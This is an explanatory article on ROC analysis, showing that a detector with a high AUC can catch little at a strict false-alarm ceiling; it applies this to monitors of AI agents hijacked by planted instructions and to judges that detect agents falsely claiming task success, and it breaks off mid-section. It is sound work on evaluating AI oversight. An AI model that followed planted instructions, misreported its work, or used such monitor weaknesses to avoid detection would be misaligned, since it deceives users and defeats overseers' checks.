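# AUC versus detection at a fixed false-alarm rate: why a judge that ranks well can still be an unusable detector

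## Scores, thresholds and the area under the detection curve

An automated detector gives each item it screens, such as an email, a medical scan or the log of an AI agent's work, a numerical score for how suspicious the item looks. It then flags every item whose score is above a fixed cut-off, called the threshold. In AI safety, the detector is usually a classifier trained on labelled examples, a language-model judge (a language model prompted to assess an item and return a verdict or a score) or an activation probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations). Some judges score quality, so a low score is suspicious. In that case, one reverses the scale so that higher means more suspicious.

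Researchers often summarize a detector with a single number, the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well its scores rank bad items above good ones across all thresholds. But whoever runs the detector must choose one threshold, usually one that rarely flags good items. At that threshold, a detector with a high AUC may catch almost no bad items.

### A detector that ranks well and catches nothing

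Suppose a detector for attacks hidden in emails scores 100 good emails and 10 bad ones. Ten of the good emails get the highest scores, perhaps because they are security newsletters that quote real attacks at length. The 10 bad emails come next, followed by the other 90 good ones. Each bad email outscores 90 of the 100 good ones, so a randomly chosen bad email has a 90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen good one, and the AUC is 0.90.

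Suppose the company that runs the mail system tolerates false alarms on at most 5% of good emails. The threshold must then be high enough that no more than five newsletters score above it. All 10 attacks score below that threshold, so the detector catches none of them. The table shows the results as the threshold moves from the top of the list to the bottom.

| Threshold sits just below | Good emails flagged | Bad emails flagged | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision |
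|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (no email exceeds it) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| the 5th newsletter | 5 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| the 10th newsletter | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| the 5th attack | 10 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 33% |
| the 10th attack | 10 | 10 | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| the last email | 100 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 9% |

The false-alarm rate, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of good items that the detector flags. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, recall or sensitivity, is the share of bad items that it flags. The operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use. The highest false-alarm rate that an operator will accept is the false-alarm ceiling, or false-alarm budget. To stay within it, the operator scores a calibration set of items known to be good and sets the threshold so that no more than the permitted share score above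 it. The email detector has a detection rate of zero at any ceiling below 10% and of 100% at a ceiling of exactly 10%, so it is useful only if the company can accept one false alarm for every ten good emails.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all screened items that are bad. The base rate in the example is 10 in 110, or 9%, but real mail would contain far fewer attacks. If the same detector screened 10,000 good emails of the same kinds and 10 attacks, the threshold just below the attacks would still give a 10% false-alarm rate and a 100% detection rate. But it would flag 1,000 good emails along with the 10 attacks, and precision would fall from 50% to about 1%.

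### The curve and what its area means

The detection curve, better known as the ROC curve, plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) for every threshold. For the email detector, it starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing is flagged. As the threshold drops past the ten newsletters, the curve runs along the horizontal axis to a false-alarm rate of 10%. It then rises vertically to a detection rate of 100% as the threshold passes the ten attacks, and runs along the top of the plot to the right-hand corner as the threshold passes the remaining 90 good emails. The area under the curve is a rectangle 0.9 wide and 1 high, or 0.90, the same number that came from comparing pairs.

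The match holds for any detector. Take m bad items and n good ones, and let the threshold sink through the list one item at a time. At each bad item the curve goes up by 1/m, and at each good item it goes right by 1/n. A step to the right adds a thin column to the area. The column is 1/n wide, and its height is the detection rate so far, which is simply the share of bad items that outscore this particular good item. Adding the columns for all n good items gives the number of pairs in which the bad item outscores the good one, divided by m × n. If a good and a bad item have the same score they pass the threshold together, the curve moves diagonally, and half of that pair's small rectangle falls under the line. A tie therefore counts half. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the formula, which in the notation used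 here reads

AUC = (1 / mn) × Σ ψ(b, g), summed over all pairs of a bad item b and a good item g,

where ψ is 1 if b has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if g has the higher score. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives an example from radiology that contrasts with the emails. A single reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-step scale. Of the scans, 58 were normal and 51 abnormal. For each rating, the last two columns below show the operating point that results from flagging every scan with that rating or a more suspicious one.

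| Rating | Normal scans | Abnormal scans | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 2 | 33 | 3% | 65% |
| Probably abnormal | 11 | 11 | 22% | 86% |
| Questionable | 6 | 2 | 33% | 90% |
| Probably normal | 6 | 2 | 43% | 94% |
| Definitely normal | 33 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Pairing each of the 58 normal scans with each of the 51 abnormal ones gives 2,958 pairs. The reader ranked 2,487 of them correctly, tied 310 and ranked 161 incorrectly. Counting each tie as half gives 2,642 out of 2,958, an AUC of 0.893, which is slightly lower than the email detector's. But with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%, the reader finds 33 of the 51 abnormal scans, while the email detector finds no attacks.

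This scale is too coarse for stricter false-alarm ceilings. Flagging only the scans rated "definitely abnormal" still produces false alarms on 2 of 58 normal scans (3.4%), so the only threshold that meets a 1% ceiling is the one that flags nothing. A language-model judge that answers on a scale of 1 to 5 can have the same problem.

All these figures are estimated from samples, so they contain chance error. The standard error is the typical size of that error, and Hanley and McNeil calculate it as 0.032 for the reader's AUC of 0.893. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 0.83 to 0.96. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in roughly 95 samples out of 100.

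Hanley and McNeil stress that the link between area and ranking holds however the scores are distributed within each group. They valued this because older methods assumed bell-shaped distributions, an assumption many investigators distrusted. But it also means that very different curves can have the same area, so the AUC alone leaves a wide range of possible detection rates at any low ceiling on the false-alarm rate.

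### Why the AUC became the usual summary

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar problems during and after the Second World War. Perception researchers adopted it for experiments in which an observer has to tell a faint signal from noise, and Lee Lusted introduced it to medicine in the 1960s. Machine learning researchers began using it later.

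There the AUC had to replace accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier gets right. Accuracy is a poor guide when bad items are rare. At its best threshold, the email detector makes ten mistakes, all false alarms, and so gets 100 of 110 emails right. A detector that never flags anything also gets 100 of 110 right. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation*, compared the two measures using six learning algorithms on six sets of medical data, and recommended the AUC wherever a single number has to do. In his statistical tests, the AUC picked up differences between algorithms more readily than accuracy did.

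The AUC is appealing mainly for two reasons. It needs no threshold, so research groups can compare detectors without first agreeing on how many false alarms are tolerable. It also does not depend on the base rate. The detection rate is calculated only from bad items and the false-alarm rate only from good ones, so changing the mixture affects neither, as long as the items within each group stay the same in kind. A laboratory can therefore build a test set that is half attacks and still estimate the AUC that would hold where attacks are one in a hundred thousand. Measures based on precision do depend on the base rate. *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* shows that a purely random test would have an AUC of ½ whatever the base rate, but an average precision (precision averaged as one works down the ranked list) equal to the base rate. An average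 precision of 0.10 is no better than chance on a set with 10% bad items, but a hundred times better than chance where one item in a thousand is bad.

Bradley also reasonably objected to quoting a single operating point. If a detector catches 60% of bad items at a 2% false-alarm rate, the reader cannot tell whether a slightly lower threshold would catch 90% or 61%. If a rival catches 70% at 4%, it is unclear which is better. Agreeing on a maximum false-alarm rate beforehand makes the two directly comparable, because both are then measured at the same rate, but it still doesn't show how they perform at slightly lower or higher rates.

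Hanley and McNeil pointed out early on that the AUC weights the two kinds of error equally, ignoring how much worse one is than the other and the real mixture of sick and healthy patients. They thought this was right for their purpose of measuring what an imaging technique could do before anyone decided how to use it. They also noted that two curves can cross and still have the same area under them. Someone about to deploy a detector has to deal mainly with what the AUC leaves out. The AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, but a deployment with a 1% ceiling on false alarms will only use the first hundredth of that range.

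### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

The alternative is to settle the ceiling and then ask how much the detector catches. Write α for the ceiling, F(t) for the false-alarm rate at threshold t and D(t) for the detection rate. The task is then to

choose t so as to maximise D(t), subject to F(t) ≤ α.

For a given score, lowering the threshold can never reduce the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, so the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps the false-alarm rate within α. Papers usually report the resulting detection rate in a form such as "true-positive rate at 1% false-positive rate".

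Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson problem, after *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933). Neyman and Pearson looked for rules that would keep an investigator from being wrong too often in the long run, having given up hope that a test could show whether any one hypothesis is true. Their example rule computes a quantity x from the observations and rejects the hypothesis when x exceeds a cut-off, chosen to reject a true hypothesis no more than, say, once in a hundred times. If the hypothesis is "this email is good" and rejecting it means flagging the email, the rule is a detector with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. A false alarm is what they called an error of the first kind, now usually called a type I error. A missed attack is a type II error, so the type II error rate is one minus the detection rate.

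Someone must choose α before applying the mathematics. Neyman and Pearson recall Laplace's question of how many votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, and answer that it depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous a released criminal would be. They write that the balance between the errors "must be left to the investigator". Bradley reaches the same conclusion from an engineering perspective. Ideally, people would minimise total cost, which is the number of false alarms times the cost of each plus the number of misses times the cost of each. Since they rarely know those costs, they set a tolerable rate for one error and use the ROC curve to minimise the other.

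If we knew exactly how probable every possible item was among good items and among bad ones, the best score would be the likelihood ratio, which is an item's probability among bad items divided by its probability among good ones. At every false-alarm rate α, no other rule has a higher detection rate. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) sets out this result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and applies the same goal, maximizing detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, to classifiers.

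By that standard, the email detector's scores are in the wrong order. Every email in its top score range is good, so the likelihood ratio there is zero, yet the detector flags these emails first. A rule that flagged only the middle band of scores would classify these 110 emails perfectly. A single threshold cannot isolate a middle band, and the AUC of 0.90 does not show that this band exists.

Even a sound method may have a poor detection rate once the false-alarm rate is capped. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) frames the problem the same way, as minimizing type II error under a preset limit on type I error. It warns that the remaining type II error can be large and illustrates this with COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. The paper proposes letting the classifier decline to decide on some items and limiting both error rates among the rest. In a working system,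 somebody would have to review the undecided cases by hand.

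## How much detection a given AUC allows at a low false-alarm rate

If the false-alarm rate can be at most 1%, the operator can use only the part of the detection curve in a strip 0.01 wide and 1 high along the left edge of the plot, so performance within that strip can change the AUC by at most 0.01. The rest of the AUC comes from thresholds that produce too many false alarms to use. The detection rate that a given AUC guarantees at a 1% false-alarm rate therefore depends on what we assume about the shape of the curve.

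### Curves of any shape

A detection curve never falls from left to right. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) shows that any nondecreasing curve from the bottom left corner to the top right is the detection curve of some possible detector.

Write A for the AUC, α for the ceiling and D for the detection rate at the ceiling. For a given D, the curve with the largest area jumps to D immediately, stays level up to the ceiling and then jumps to 100%. All that is missing from the full square is a rectangle α wide and 1 − D high, so

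A ≤ 1 − α(1 − D).

With D = 0, this becomes A ≤ 1 − α, so a detector can have an AUC as high as 0.99 and still catch nothing at a 1% false-alarm ceiling. The email detector catches nothing at any ceiling below 10%, and its AUC of 0.90 is the highest the bound allows for such a detector.

Of the ROC curves that reach detection rate D at a false-alarm ceiling α, the one with the smallest area stays at zero until α, jumps to D there, and stays flat to the right-hand edge. The area under it is a rectangle 1 − α wide and D high, so A ≥ D(1 − α). An AUC of 0.80 therefore allows at most 0.80/0.99, or 81%, detection at a 1% ceiling. Without further assumptions, the detection rate at that AUC and ceiling could be anywhere from 0% to 81%.

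*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) gives the same two limits for the reverse problem, finding the AUC from one known operating point. In Sameni's example, a detection rate of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 25% leaves the AUC anywhere between 0.60 and 0.95. Medical researchers had met this problem earlier, because a published test often comes with only one operating point, and *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information* (van den Hout, 2003) derived limits for it. Stein proves similar results in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* and tightens them for curves he calls well-behaved.

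A high AUC guarantees better-than-random detection at some threshold, but the guarantee is weak when bad items are rare. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) proves that, for an AUC of A, the detection rate at some threshold is at least 2A times the false-alarm rate. If the ratio were lower at every threshold, the ROC curve would lie below a straight line with area A under it, so the AUC would be less than A. For an AUC of 0.80 the guaranteed ratio is 1.6, compared with 1 for random flagging. If one item in a hundred is bad, the ratio must be 99 for half of all flags to be correct. The paper also warns that the guaranteed point may lie at a degenerate threshold.

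### Concave curves

The limits are much tighter if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. A straight line between any two points on such a curve never passes above it. The curve's slope at a given score is that score's likelihood ratio. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave exactly when this ratio never falls as the score rises, so that a higher score never makes an item less likely to be bad. The email detector fails this condition because its highest scores all belong to newsletters.

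The upper limit on detection needs only two straight lines. Draw one from the bottom left corner to the point (α, D) and another from there to the top right corner. A concave curve through that point lies on or above both. The area under the first line is αD/2 and the area under the second is (1 − α)(1 + D)/2, which add up to (1 + D − α)/2. The AUC is at least this large, so

D ≤ 2A − 1 + α.

For the lower limit, suppose first that D is at most one half. Because the curve only ever flattens, some straight line touches it at (α, D) and never passes below it. Let h be the height at which this line meets the left edge of the plot. The curve starts at zero, so h cannot be negative, and it ends at 1, so the line reaches height 1 at or before the right edge. Its slope is (D − h)/α, and it therefore reaches the top of the plot at a false-alarm rate of α(1 − h)/(D − h). The triangle between the line,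 the left edge and the top lies wholly above the curve, so it must fit into the missing area:

1 − A ≥ α(1 − h)² / (2(D − h)).

The right-hand side is smallest when h = 0. To see this, note that D(1 − h)² − (D − h) equals h(1 − 2D + hD), which is never negative while D is at most one half. Setting h to zero gives 1 − A ≥ α/(2D), or

D ≥ α / (2(1 − A)).

When the AUC is below 1 − α, the right-hand side of the inequality is below one half, so the inequality also holds for any D above one half. For a higher AUC, the smallest triangle has a different h, and the limit becomes D ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/(2α).

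At an AUC of 0.80 and a 1% ceiling, these formulas give a detection rate between 2.5% and 61%. Two imaginary detectors show why the range is so wide. The first gives 60% of the good items lower scores than any bad item, and scores the other 40% no differently from the bad ones. A random bad item outscores a random good one with probability 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80, but the detector catches only 2.5% of bad items at a 1% ceiling because it can't tell them from the remaining good ones. The second gives 60% of the *bad* items higher scores than any good item, and scores the rest no differently from the good ones. Its AUC is also 0.80, but it catches slightly over 60% of bad items at the same ceiling. Clearing harmless items raises the AUC as much as recognizing harmful ones, but does much less for detection at a low ceiling.

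Gneiting and Vogel observe that curves drawn from real data typically aren't concave, though there is a good theoretical case for assuming concavity. Ghosal and Chen (2024), in *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis*, point out that where a curve dips below the chance line (the diagonal that random scores would produce), better operating points are available with the same detection rate or the same false-alarm rate. Gneiting and Vogel also cite medical statisticians who consider it irrational, even unethical, to base decisions directly on a score with a non-concave curve.

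An operator can fill in the dents in such a curve by flagging at random. Suppose the company lowers the email threshold to just below the attacks, so that ten newsletters and ten attacks exceed it, and then tosses a coin to decide whether to flag each of the 20. On average it flags 5% of good emails and 50% of attacks, whereas the plain threshold at a 5% ceiling caught no attacks. Random flagging can reach any point on the straight line between two operating points, so the lower limit above then applies to any detector. But few operators would want to explain random flagging to a customer, and most detectors use a plain threshold, so the limits for curves of any shape still matter.

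### Bell-shaped scores

The limits leave a wide range, and a model of the scores helps to show which values are plausible within it. The most common model assumes that the scores of good items follow one normal (bell-shaped) distribution and those of bad items another. Let the good scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, a measure of how widely they spread, and let μ₁ and σ₁ be the same quantities for the bad scores. The difference between a random bad score and a random good one is then also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₀² + σ₁². The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

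A = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To flag 1% of good items, the threshold must be 2.326 standard deviations above their mean. The detection rate at that threshold is

D = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀ − 2.326σ₀) / σ₁).

If both spreads are 1 and the AUC is 0.80, the two means are 0.842 × √2 = 1.190 apart, because Φ(0.842) = 0.80. The average bad item then scores 2.326 − 1.190 = 1.136 below the threshold, so the detector catches Φ(−1.136) = 12.8% of bad items. The next table repeats the calculation for higher AUCs and lists the results beside the limits. Its percentages are calculated from the formulas, not measured on real detectors.

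| AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms, curve of any shape | Concave curve | Normal scores, equal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% to 81% | 2.5% to 61% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 0% to 91% | 5% to 81% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0% to 96% | 10% to 91% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0% to 100% | 50% to 99% | 83% |

Gneiting and Vogel propose calling an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 "substantial" and one between 0.85 and 0.95 "strong". Under this rather favourable model, a detector with an AUC of 0.90, the middle of the "strong" range, misses seven in ten bad items when the false-alarm rate is capped at 1%, and nine in ten when it is capped at 0.1%.

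Knowing the detection rate at a single false-alarm rate leaves the AUC just as uncertain. A concave curve with 13% detection at 1% false alarms can have an AUC anywhere from 0.56 to 0.96. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/sigdetinR* gives a formula by Zhang and Mueller for cases where only one operating point is known. It takes the midpoint of this range, here 0.76, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't show how wide the range is.

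Assuming equal spreads is convenient, but the results change sharply without that assumption. The next table, also calculated from the model, keeps the AUC at 0.80 and doubles the spread of one group at a time.

| Step | Equal spreads | Good items vary twice as much | Bad items vary twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of good scores | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of bad scores | 1 | 1 | 2 |
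| Distance between means for an AUC of 0.80 | 1.190 | 1.882 | 1.882 |
| Threshold, measured from the good mean | 2.326 | 4.653 | 2.326 |
| Threshold minus bad mean, in standard deviations of the bad scores | 1.136 | 2.771 | 0.222 |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 12.8% | 0.3% | 41.2% |

When good items' scores vary twice as much as bad items' scores, a threshold that flags 1% of good items catches only 0.3% of bad ones, which is worse than flagging items at random. The ROC curve stays below the chance line until the false-alarm rate reaches about 3%. It is not concave, and Gneiting and Vogel note that a curve from two normal distributions is concave only if the spreads are equal. A threshold that flags 20% of good items catches 58% of bad ones, so acting on a random one in twenty of those flags lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and catches 2.9% of bad items. The best rule that uses only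 this score flags a narrow band of scores where bad items are relatively most common, and even it would catch only about 3.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

Such curves could be an artefact of the normal model, which can produce hooks, stretches where a curve crosses below the chance line. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating studies in which several readers rate the same cases, infers that real curves probably have no hooks, citing an observation by Pan and Metz that fits to reliable data sets do not produce them. But the paper accepts spread ratios of up to 4 as realistic, because hooks become noticeable at typical AUCs only beyond that. The example above has a ratio of 2, and its hook occupies the first 3% of the horizontal axis. Someone looking at the whole plot could easily miss it, but a detector with a 1% false-alarm ceiling has to work in that range.

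### The good items that set the threshold

These gaps arise because a few good items with very high scores determine the threshold, while every good item counts equally in the AUC. Suppose an operator calibrates a detector on 1,000 good emails and allows a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The detector can flag ten of those emails but not eleven, so the threshold cannot be lower than the eleventh-highest score. The 989 emails ranked below that could all score much lower without changing the threshold.

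Suppose the detector has an AUC of 0.95 and detects 50% of attacks at this threshold. Now suppose a quirk gives 11 of the 1,000 good emails higher scores than any attack, while all other scores stay the same. Each of the 11 can reduce the AUC by at most 0.001, so the AUC is still at least 0.939, but the detection rate falls to zero. Someone comparing detectors would hardly notice a drop in AUC from 0.95 to 0.94.

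This is also why a wider spread among good items lowers detection so much in the normal model. It pushes the top 1% far above the rest, which raises the threshold. A wider spread among bad items leaves the threshold unchanged and pushes some of them over it. Real detectors with similar AUCs, including those that guard AI agents against planted instructions, can also differ widely in detection.

In some studies, most of the AUC comes from a part of the curve where there are no data. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* gives an example from radiologists' readings of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel. Drawing a full curve from the radiologists' confidence scores meant extrapolating far beyond the observed operating points, and for two of the five readers shown, two standard fitting methods extrapolated very differently from the same data. Statisticians who care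 about only part of the curve can instead use the partial AUC, the area over a chosen range of false-alarm rates, which *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) describes.

### A misplaced threshold or missing separation

A classifier with a good AUC can also have a low detection rate because its threshold is in the wrong place, which is a much less serious problem. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and people often flag everything above 0.5 without checking the resulting false-alarm rate.

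In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1.43 million real and AI-generated images, and a harder subset, REALIS-Expert, in which the two kinds closely resemble each other in content and quality. The detector LASTED, which they had trained on their own data, reached an AUC of 0.81 on this subset. But at the default threshold of 0.5, it caught only 12% of the generated images and flagged fewer than 0.05% of the real ones, because nearly all images of both kinds scored below 0.5.

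The subset has about 60,000 real images, so LASTED raised fewer than 30 false alarms, while a 1% ceiling would have allowed 600. An operator with that ceiling should lower the threshold, which would either leave detection at 12% or raise it. If the ROC curve is concave, detection could reach at most 2 × 0.81 − 1 + 0.01, or 63%. Detecting 12% is not a bad result at such a strict operating point. A detector with the same AUC, and normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes, would catch about 2% at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

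DMID, another detector in the study, is harder to judge. Gushchin and colleagues cite it as a second example of high AUC with low recall. On images from one generator, it has an AUC of about 0.92 but catches 35% at the default threshold, where it flags less than 1% of real images. The equal-spread model gives 37% detection for that AUC at exactly 1% false alarms, so DMID's 35% may be roughly what its separation permits. How much a lower threshold would help depends on how far below 1% its false-alarm rate is and on the shape of its ROC curve.

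EFFORT errs in the opposite direction, flagging 59% of the real images in the subset. Its threshold is too low, and raising it would bring the false alarms down to any ceiling, but would not improve its poor separation of real and generated images. Its AUC on the subset's open-source generators is 0.667, which limits detection at 1% false alarms to 34% if the ROC curve is concave, and to about 4% under the equal-spread model.

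A shift in the scores can make a threshold unsuitable even if the ranking doesn't change. Gushchin and colleagues sorted images by an automated aesthetic rating and averaged the results of 16 detectors. From the lowest-rated fifth of images to the highest-rated fifth, the false-alarm rate rose from 8.8% to 16.0% and the miss rate fell from 58.4% to 45.0%. The AUC, averaged with equal weight for each generator, hardly changed. Higher-rated images, both real and generated, received higher detector scores, so a fixed threshold flagged more of each.

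An operator can check whether the threshold or the scores are limiting detection by setting the threshold so that the false-alarm rate on a calibration set equals the ceiling, then measuring detection again on known bad items. If detection rises to a useful level, the old threshold was the problem. If it stays low, good and bad items are mixed together among the highest scores, and lowering the threshold further would push the false-alarm rate above the ceiling. The operator then has to accept more false alarms or get different scores, for instance by retraining the detector on the good items that currently score highest.

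## How the false-alarm ceiling is set

Most of the examples so far have used a ceiling of 1%, but there is no special reason to choose that number. Whether it is strict enough depends on how rare bad items are, what happens after an alarm, and who is harmed by a false one. An operator can set the ceiling based on how precise the flags need to be, how many alarms staff can read, how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, or how much harm false alarms do to people. These methods can give very different ceilings for the same detector.

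### Required precision

Suppose one item in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 50% of bad items at a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are bad and 99,900 are good. The detector flags 50 of the bad items and 999 of the good ones, so its precision is 4.8%, or about 20 false alarms for every true one.

In symbols, with π for the base rate, D for the detection rate, F for the false-alarm rate and P for precision, Bayes' rule gives

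P = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Solving for F gives the ceiling that a chosen precision requires:

F = D × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P.

If half of all flags must be correct, the ceiling in this example is 0.50 × 0.001/0.999, or 0.05%, which is 20 times lower than 1%. The ceiling also depends on the base rate, which is often a guess. If bad items are ten times rarer than the operator assumed, the ceiling has to be about ten times lower.

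The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but a detector that catches 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate will usually catch less at 0.05%. The operator therefore needs a point on the detection curve where the ratio D/F is at least (1 − π)/π × P/(1 − P). On a concave curve this ratio never falls as the threshold rises, so the ceiling is the highest false-alarm rate at which the ratio meets this minimum. The next table gives results for a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Its last two columns assume normally distributed scores with equal spreads.

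| Required precision | Required D/F | Ceiling if detection stayed at 50% | Ceiling and detection, AUC 0.90 | Ceiling and detection, AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 0.45% | 0.08%, catching 9% | 0.72%, catching 80% |
| 50% | 999 | 0.05% | 0.0004%, catching 0.4% | 0.05%, catching 50% |
| 90% | 8,991 | 0.006% | under 0.0001%, catching under 0.01% | 0.0025%, catching 22% |

With an AUC of 0.90, an operator who wants half of all flags to be correct will catch one bad item in 250.

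### Precision in a study of hijacked agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this arithmetic to detectors of AI agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in an email or web page. The detectors look for signs of a hijack in the agent's record of tool use. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. A security team would probably face a far smaller share, and would not know what it was.

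One of their own detectors is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that uses counts of the tools called and ten features such as session length. It had an AUC of 0.879 on synthetic sessions from a benchmark called AgentDrift. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, which fixes the detection rate in advance but doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. On test sessions, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of good sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for every attack caught. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.77 × 0.02/0.98, or 1.6%.

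A small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls had an AUC of 0.936. It flagged 4.5% of good sessions and caught 68% of attacks, for a precision of 0.238 at the same base rate. Its AUC was only 0.057 higher, but its precision was three times as high, partly because its threshold turned out stricter on the test sessions than intended.

The choice of good sessions mattered as much. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary good sessions but 38.7% of the hard ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 if all good sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. The precision of 0.076 comes from a test set in which 27% of the good sessions were hard. Nobody knows the right percentage for a real company.

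An operator has to specify which good items a ceiling covers. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a limit on the average false-alarm rate does not limit the rate in the worst-affected group. An operator could set the same ceiling for every group or different ceilings for different groups, but either option requires enough calibration items from each group.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for judging whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. They ran it with two language models on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, and used the models' yes-or-no verdicts instead of choosing a threshold.

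| Model behind the prompt | AUC | Attacks flagged | Good sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |

The two judges have almost equal AUCs, but their verdicts put them at very different operating points. The second precision is uncertain (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591), and it did not hold on AgentDrift, where the Claude version flagged 31% of good sessions and its precision fell to 0.054.

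### Review capacity

Sometimes the limit is the number of alarms that people can read. Suppose staff can read C alarms a day and the system screens N items. Then

(1 − π)NF + πND ≤ C.

When bad items are very rare, the second term is negligible, and the ceiling is C divided by the number of good items. A team that can read 50 alarms a day from 100,000 items needs a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05%.

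When bad items are more common, true alarms take up some of the reading time. A company might have 1,000 agent sessions a day, 2% of them attacks, and staff who can read 30 alarms a day. A detector that catches 77% of the 20 attacks produces about 15 true alarms, which leaves time for only 15 false ones. The ceiling is therefore 15 out of 980 good sessions, or 1.5%, rather than the 3.1% that comes from dividing all 30 alarms by 980. At the thresholds that Abbasi and colleagues used, the regression would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions and the neural network 58, both more than the staff could read.

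### A cap on all flags

Many teams with limited reading time set no ceiling on false alarms. They review a fixed share of all items, starting with the highest scores. This is a cap on the flag rate r, which counts both true and false alarms:

r = πD + (1 − π)F.

A cap on the share of items reviewed can limit detection even when the detector makes no mistakes. If 45% of items are bad and the team reviews 10% of all items, a perfect detector catches only 10/45, or 22%, of the bad ones.

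This affects a comparison in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which studies "false success", where an agent reports that it has finished a task but the system's records show otherwise. The transcripts came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. The best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message, had an AUC of 0.64. Advani compared it with a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs. When each flagged the 10% of transcripts it scored highest, the judge caught 13% of false successes and the classifier caught 72%.

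Advani also gives the precision of each, so we can calculate the base rate as π = P × r/D, and from that the false-alarm rate.

| At a 10% flag rate | Simple classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 72% | 13% |
| Precision | 50% | 58% |
| Implied base rate | 7% | 45% |
| Highest possible detection rate | 100% | 22% |
| Implied false-alarm rate | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The two were evidently tested on different mixtures of false and real successes. The full collection has 616 false successes, 7% of the total, and 8,146 real ones, while the judges' smaller set had about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Comparing 72% with 13% is therefore unfair to the judge, which could not have exceeded 22%.

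The classifier still caught far more false successes at a lower false-alarm rate. Interpolating between the judge's results at flag rates of 10% and 20% suggests that the judge would catch about 16% of false successes if they made up only 7% of its transcripts. The mismatch explains little of the judge's poor result.

But the classifier may do worse than 72% on new tasks. Advani reports an AUC of 0.94 when the training and test transcripts can come from the same tasks, and 0.83 when the tasks are different. The 72% probably comes from the easier, same-task test, because the classifier's results at flag rates of 5%, 10% and 20% imply an AUC of at least 0.91 if its detection curve is concave. Under the equal-spread model, an AUC of 0.83 would give about 46% detection at the same flag rate and base rate.

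### The relative cost of the two errors

A third approach puts a cost on each error. Let M be the cost of a miss and K the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per item is

π(1 − D)M + (1 − π)FK.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both D and F. The change is worthwhile as long as the misses it prevents save more than the extra false alarms cost. On a concave curve, the operator should stop where the slope of the curve has fallen to

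dD/dF = (1 − π)/π × K/M.

The table applies this to the equal-spread model with an AUC of 0.90 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

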